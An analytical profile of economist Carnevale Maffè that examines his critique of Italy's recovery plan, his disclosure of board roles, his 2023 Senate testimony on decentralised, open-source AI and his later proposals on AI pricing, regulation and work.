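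Romano and Maranzano (2021) also defended the draft in *Le vere intenzioni di chi mette in croce la maggioranza*. They admitted that it had limits but thought these could be worked on, and they suspected that many critics really wanted to bring down the government. Later that year, the two economists and a colleague at Bocconi came close to Carnevale Maffè's view in *The European industrial challenge and the Italian NRRP* (Maranzano, Noera and Romano, 2021). They concluded that the plan formally followed European guidelines but failed to address the priorities of the EU's industrial strategy.

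The strongest objection to his argument is that using technology can matter as much as making it. A small manufacturer may gain more productivity from installing good foreign software than from a subsidised Italian rival to Microsoft. He cited Gaia-X, a European project for linked and secure cloud services, as an example of what to fund, but it has so far produced mainly standards, and American companies still dominate Europe's cloud market.

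His two arguments are also hard to reconcile. He doesn't trust politicians to decide who may buy a bank, yet under his recovery plan they would choose which technologies get billions. Private co-investment would help, because investors with their own money at risk have a reason to avoid hopeless projects, but politicians would still have a lot of influence.

His pessimism about the plan looks justified so far. De Romanis (2026), in *Perché il Pnrr non ha funzionato*, reports that the government itself expects the plan to reduce Italy's potential growth by about 0.2 percentage points in 2025–2029. That is a poor result for about €200 billion, although it doesn't show whether Carnevale Maffè's version would have worked.

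### Whether outlets mention his board roles

Someone reading his views on an industry would want to know whether he helps to run a company in it. Outlets and event organisers mostly give only his academic title:

| Date | Source | Subject | Description of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Carnevale Maffè, slides | Recovery plan | Bocconi and SDA Bocconi |
| September 2023 | Formiche | Telecoms | Strategy teacher at SDA Bocconi |
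| January 2025 | Formiche | EU trade policy | Chairman of Fondazione Riccagioia |
| February 2025 | MOW, quoting Milano Finanza | Bank takeovers | Teacher at SDA Bocconi |
| September 2025 | Carnevale Maffé, slides | Banking | Professor at SDA Bocconi |
| September 2026 | Formiche | Globalisation | Strategy teacher at Bocconi |

The one exception, beside an article on trade policy, names a farming research foundation and suggests he was still its chairman in January 2025.

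Disclosure would matter most in his commentary on banking. He was chairman of Smart Bank in 2023, according to UPA, but may have left before he wrote about the takeovers. If he was still chairman, readers should have been told, even though the chairman of a small bank had no obvious stake in which bids succeeded. MOW's description also doesn't show what Milano Finanza printed under his name.

The recovery plan is a less clear case. In 2023 he was an independent director of United Ventures, whose young companies could have gained from the public investment he recommended, but IT companies like Kirey and Deda might have gained from the software purchases he criticised.

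Readers who looked him up would have learned little more. Formiche's author page mentions his seat at ABI Lab but no company boards. Encompass lists his academic posts and a European Commission committee. SDA Bocconi discloses that he is a director of and adviser to venture capital funds, companies and financial institutions, but it doesn't name them, so readers can't check whether a column concerns one of them.

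## His argument for distributed artificial intelligence

Carnevale Maffè wrote about the power of digital companies long before ChatGPT. His essays include "Google, l'impresa-nazione" ("Google, the company-nation", 2010), "L'internet dei doveri" ("The internet of duties", 2015) and "L'impero digitale colpisce ancora" ("The digital empire strikes back", 2020). In February 2023 he wrote about ChatGPT for Vanity Fair.

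He made his fullest argument about AI on 1 June 2023, by video link, to the Italian Senate's committee on culture, education and research. The committee was starting an inquiry into AI and heard him together with Roberto Marseglia, an engineer. According to the official transcript, Senato della Repubblica's *Indagine conoscitiva sull’impatto dell’intelligenza artificiale nei settori di competenza della 7ª Commissione* (2023), he began by saying he was speaking both as a strategy teacher and as a director of investment funds focused mostly on AI. Readers of his columns usually learn less than this. The fund role was relevant because he went on to ask for public money for European AI, and the funds invested in Italian AI companies.

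### The danger of central control

He told the senators not to fear AI itself. He thought the greatest danger was that centralised control of AI would upset the balance of democracy, so he wanted AI to be "distributed and controlled by human beings".

He said little about how the damage would happen, but election interference is one possible example. If most Italians got their news from one company's chatbot, the company could make its answers about one party slightly less flattering in the weeks before a vote, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. A biased chatbot would reach fewer voters and stand out from the rest if people used twenty from different suppliers.

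The threats he describes in his testimony all come from the people, companies and states that control AI. He does not discuss AI systems that pursue aims of their own. That omission matters because his remedy, spreading a system across thousands of computers, takes power away from a single owner but also makes the system harder to switch off. Misuse is also harder to stop, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers if criminals find a use for it, but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

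### Four remedies

His first remedy was open source AI, whose code and components anyone can inspect, run and change. He wanted Italy and Europe to become the world headquarters of the developers who make it. If a school used a program to mark essays, for example, a university could test it for bias by changing the surnames on a few hundred essays and comparing the marks, even if the program were closed. But the program would have to be open for the university to search the training data for the cause, fix the fault and run the corrected version itself.

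He also argued that open source would make AI "explainable", which is mostly wrong. A neural network's behaviour depends less on its code than on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. Reading all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model at one per second would take more than 200 years, and the reader would still not know why the model gave an essay six out of ten. Published weights let researchers run valuable experiments on a model, but they don't explain its behaviour. He came close to admitting this later in the hearing, when he said that it wouldn't be very easy to understand what goes through a neural network's head and that we would have to teach our children to do it.

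The second remedy was data spaces, which are shared, quality-checked pools of data with agreed rules on who may use them and how. He would start with education and perhaps go on to journalism, health care and transport. A revision assistant for history pupils, for example, could answer only from textbooks and archives that had passed a check, and would probably make fewer mistakes than a chatbot trained on the whole internet. But he didn't tell the senators who would do the checking. That is a more serious problem for journalism than for drug doses, which doctors can test, because a public body that certified some newspapers as reliable would have the kind of central power he was warning about.

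Third, he proposed self-sovereign identity, a system in which people hold their own personal data and grant or refuse each request to use it. He compared the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to shutting the gate after the oxen had escaped. Under his system, a hospital's algorithm might request three months of blood sugar readings from a diabetic patient. She could share the readings but not her address, and the system would record her answer. At present, the hospital might copy her whole file to a distant server, and she could no longer keep track of it.

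This is attractive, but permission works better for looking up data than for training. If the patient changes her mind after a model has been trained on her readings, the hospital can delete the file but can't easily remove its effect on the model's weights. People who face many requests also tend to stop reading them, as they do with cookie notices. The EU has since passed a law requiring member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, which lets them prove their age, for example, without revealing other personal details. The wallet gives them some of the control he wanted, but not over data that AI companies have already collected.

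His last remedy was edge computing, or processing data close to its source. Nobody minds waiting a few seconds for a chatbot's answer, he said, but delays matter in transport, medical care and security. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost three metres in a fifth of a second, so it could hit a pedestrian if its computer has to consult a distant data centre before braking. He criticised Italy's new national cloud for public bodies as fifteen years late and still centralised.

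The main weakness of his argument is that he treated distributed computers and distributed power as nearly the same thing. A carmaker can put a computer in every car and still control all of them from one office with a software update. Another senator, Francesco Verducci, raised the precedent of the internet at the hearing. He said people in the 1990s expected the network to be neutral, but the companies that own it came to dominate it. Open source and self-sovereign identity serve Carnevale Maffè's purpose better than edge computing, because they change who may make decisions as well as where the machines are.

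### Computing power and Senator Crisanti's questions

He admitted that Europe was badly placed to build any of this. The United States had 53% of the world's cloud capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that rent out computing power, and the EU had 16% (he had said 16–18% in his opening statement). Europe's capacity was also split into parts that didn't work together. He put Italy in "Serie C", the third tier of Italian football. The 16% figure probably overstates Europe's position, since it appears to count data centres by location, and American companies run many of those in Europe.

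In November 2024 he presented more such comparisons to a conference in Rome. Carnevale Maffé (2024), in *A.I. & Produttivita’*, asked whether Italy wanted to celebrate AI's wedding with the "dried figs" of the AS/400, an IBM business computer from 1988. In Italian, a wedding with dried figs is a grand project on a tiny budget. The table combines his figures from both occasions:

| Measure | United States | Europe |
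|---|---|---|
| Share of hyperscale cloud capacity | 53% | 16% |
| Data centres, March 2024 | 5,381 | 521 in Germany, 168 in Italy |
| Foundation models (large models that others build on) | 109 | 7 |
| Share of AI patents | 21% | 2% at most |
| AI start-ups founded | Nearly 5,000 | Under 1,000 |

Some of these measures are weak, but every row points the same way. A count of data centres ignores their size. Patents are also a poor guide, because China had 61% of them, nearly three times the American share, yet his slides show the United States leading the world in foundation models.

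Andrea Crisanti, a microbiologist and senator for the centre-left Democratic Party, asked at the hearing how far behind Italy was and how much it would have to invest just to understand how these systems worked. He said Europe talked about transparency but lacked the tools to check for it. He added that because AI could modify its own algorithms, a system might be different a month later.

Carnevale Maffè replied with the figures on cloud capacity. When Crisanti asked whether the money for the supercomputer in Bologna had been wasted, he said it was welcome and well spent, but that big computing centres were only half of the problem and the other half was collecting clean and correct data from sensors. This was a fair answer about infrastructure, but he gave no estimate of the investment needed and did not respond to the point about changing models.

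He had a good response available, because the chatbots of 2023 changed mostly when their makers updated them, and users of a closed service have no control over those updates. A school that runs an open model can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes, and an inspector can check that the files haven't changed. Open source therefore helps more with Crisanti's problem of changing models than with the problem of explaining them.

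### A "NATO" and a price for AI

Another senator asked about a voluntary code of conduct that the EU and the United States were discussing that day. Carnevale Maffè answered that the West needed "a NATO of AI", because AI was a new border to defend. He said that, alongside military cooperation, Europe and America should together become "the world's factory of rules".

An alliance would give Europe more influence over American developers than it has alone. But he also told the senators that Europe could not depend on other people's computing capacity, and it would do so in an alliance where the United States has 53% of that capacity and Europe has 16%. His later remarks also weaken the case for an alliance, since by 2025 he was telling bankers that the United States had become a source of uncertainty.

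His most original proposal was an "AI price". He said Europe was going to put a carbon price on those who rejected environmental principles, and would similarly put a price on those who rejected transparency and accountability in the use of data. He added that, as a classical liberal, he was not a protectionist and didn't want to seem like one. Classical liberals favour free trade and a state that does little more than protect people from harm.

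The proposal can pass that test. Suppose a Californian company and a Milanese one each sell schools an essay-marking program for €10 per pupil, and neither will reveal how it works. A classical liberal could accept charging both €2 for their secrecy if it harms pupils. Charging only the Californian program €2 would be a 20% tariff. As he worded it, the proposal is like the first case, because it would charge anyone who rejected the principles. But he defended it by talking about borders that nobody may violate, which is how people usually defend tariffs.

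A bigger difficulty is measuring secrecy. Governments can charge for carbon dioxide by the tonne because each tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but secrecy has no such unit. Officials would have to judge how transparent each system was, and European companies would lobby them to judge foreign rivals harshly.

A price also lets a company pay and carry on. That makes sense for carbon, where the aim is to reduce total emissions cheaply, but it is odd for values he considered inviolable. The American companies he called "too rich and too powerful" could easily afford the price. A plain duty to disclose, with the same penalties for everyone, would fit his liberalism better.

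### Where to invest, and how to examine students

He advised the senators to fund three or four fields, chosen from welfare, health, education, public transport, journalism and the green transition. Specialising makes sense for a country with less to spend. Marseglia put the cost of training ChatGPT at about 100 million, which he thought would be hard to raise in Italy for a project that might not succeed. Carnevale Maffè's evidence for Europe's strengths was thin, though. Europe published more papers on AI in education than the United States and was second only to China, but the seven foundation models in his later slides suggest that this research doesn't necessarily lead to products.

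He also said that Bocconi, which had relied almost entirely on written exams for about twenty years, would largely have to return to oral ones, because a written text no longer showed what a student knew. He is right about essays written at home, but written exams in a supervised room without computers would also work and would be cheaper. Examining 200 students orally for 20 minutes each takes 67 hours, and confident talkers may do better than they deserve.

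By June 2025 he had a different answer, when he told a meeting of small manufacturers in Varese that he now marked the prompts his students gave ChatGPT instead of their assignments, according to VareseNews' *Non correggo più i compiti ma i prompt che i miei studenti* (2025). The oral exam was the better idea because, although a good prompt shows that a student understands the problem, the student can also ask ChatGPT to write it.

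### The "stochastic parrot"

In the same testimony he called generative AI a "stochastic parrot", which repeats, in a statistically reliable way, words it has read. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had made the phrase famous in a 2021 paper. It fitted badly with what he said a few minutes later, when he cited a Stanford analysis and told the senators that GPT-4 scored over 85% in subjects including microeconomics, chemistry and physics, and was better than most of his university's students.

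A parrot that had seen enough similar questions could perhaps pass exams, but it could not produce mathematics that nobody had written down. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, May 2026, "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..."). Researchers then used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), Terence Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it.

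The description was a simplification in 2023 and is now wrong. That weakens one of his remedies, because he also told the senators that AI was not much more than the sum of its data. If that were true, certified data would be nearly enough to make AI trustworthy. But a model that can find a proof that isn't in its data can also reach bad conclusions that way. Data spaces would still help it get facts right, but someone would also have to test how it reasons and behaves.

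### How his view changed after 2023

He seems to have dropped the parrot comparison himself. In his 2024 slides, he describes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, as "autonomous software". The slides also list agents that pursue goals or choose whichever action promises the most benefit, but he presents these as tools for a company's departments and doesn't discuss there what happens if the goals are wrong.

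His attitude to regulation changed more. In 2023 he wanted Europe to help write the world's rules, with legal compliance built in from the start. In 2024 he listed fourteen things that a start-up must do under the EU's AI Act before it can release an educational application, and he emphasised the word "before". Several resemble what he had asked the senators for, including suitable training data, automatic records, output that users can interpret and human oversight. Education was also a field in which he had hoped Europe would excel.

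The list of fourteen duties exaggerates the burden on start-ups. Fourteen is a lot for a company of five people, and it is reasonable to want rules and dislike the ones that arrive, but the full set covers only "high-risk" educational systems, such as those that mark pupils or decide admissions. Their makers can normally do the conformity assessment themselves, and only companies from outside the EU need an authorised representative. The maximum fine on the slide is €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a start-up the lower figure is the limit, so one with a turnover of €1 million would risk up to €30,000. The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

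Data remained central to his thinking, but his emphasis changed. In 2023 he wanted citizens to decide who could use their data, while in Varese he told companies to become "rich in data" or be left behind. These positions conflict for a bank or a shop, which can follow his advice only by using data about its customers. They don't conflict for a manufacturer that uses readings from its own machines, because this doesn't affect anyone's privacy.

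Since 2024 he has talked mostly about work. He had told the senators to treat generative AI like the mechanical loom and let it do the plain weaving while people kept the embroidery. The comparison is apt but less comforting than he intended, because cloth became cheap while hand-weavers' wages fell for decades. In Varese he cited forecasts that AI tools would replace up to 40% of legal jobs.

His most detailed response is to propose another market. In *Dual-Use Education*, Carnevale Maffè (2026) argued that companies which use workers without training them impose a cost on society, "organisational CO2". He proposed making them buy "Competence Offset Credits" from organisations that train more people than they need. For example, a law firm that replaced its trainees with AI would pay one that still taught beginners. The reasoning is sound, since firms do underinvest in training when rivals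 can hire away the people they train. But the scheme has the same flaw as the AI price, because skill is as hard to measure as secrecy. He also wanted a secondary market in training derivatives, with futures and options, which would be risky while nobody could agree what the credits were worth.

In the same slides, he called for a "fifth freedom" in the EU, covering infrastructure, data and talent, alongside the free movement of goods, services, capital and people. So he still supported a common European base for AI, though he no longer put the danger to democracy first.

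In November 2026 he proposed using AI to turn the unwritten skills managers learn from experience into mathematical models, according to Zazoom's *Ai Maffè Sda Bocconi* (2026). A purchasing manager may know which supplier will deliver late. A model of that knowledge would still be useful after she retired, but it would also make her easier to replace before then. Under the principle he set out in 2023, the company should need her permission, and she would be wise to ask for a share of the gains.

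On 1 December he told a business audience in Brescia that Italy needed a new "constitution of labour", under which employers would pay for judgement, responsibility and knowledge instead of hours. Giornale di Brescia reported the speech in *Cardinale Maffè* (2026), a headline that gets his surname wrong. Paying this way suits managers and consultants, whose hours were never a good measure of their worth. It is riskier for employees with less bargaining power, because anyone can count hours, but the employer would usually decide whose judgement was good.
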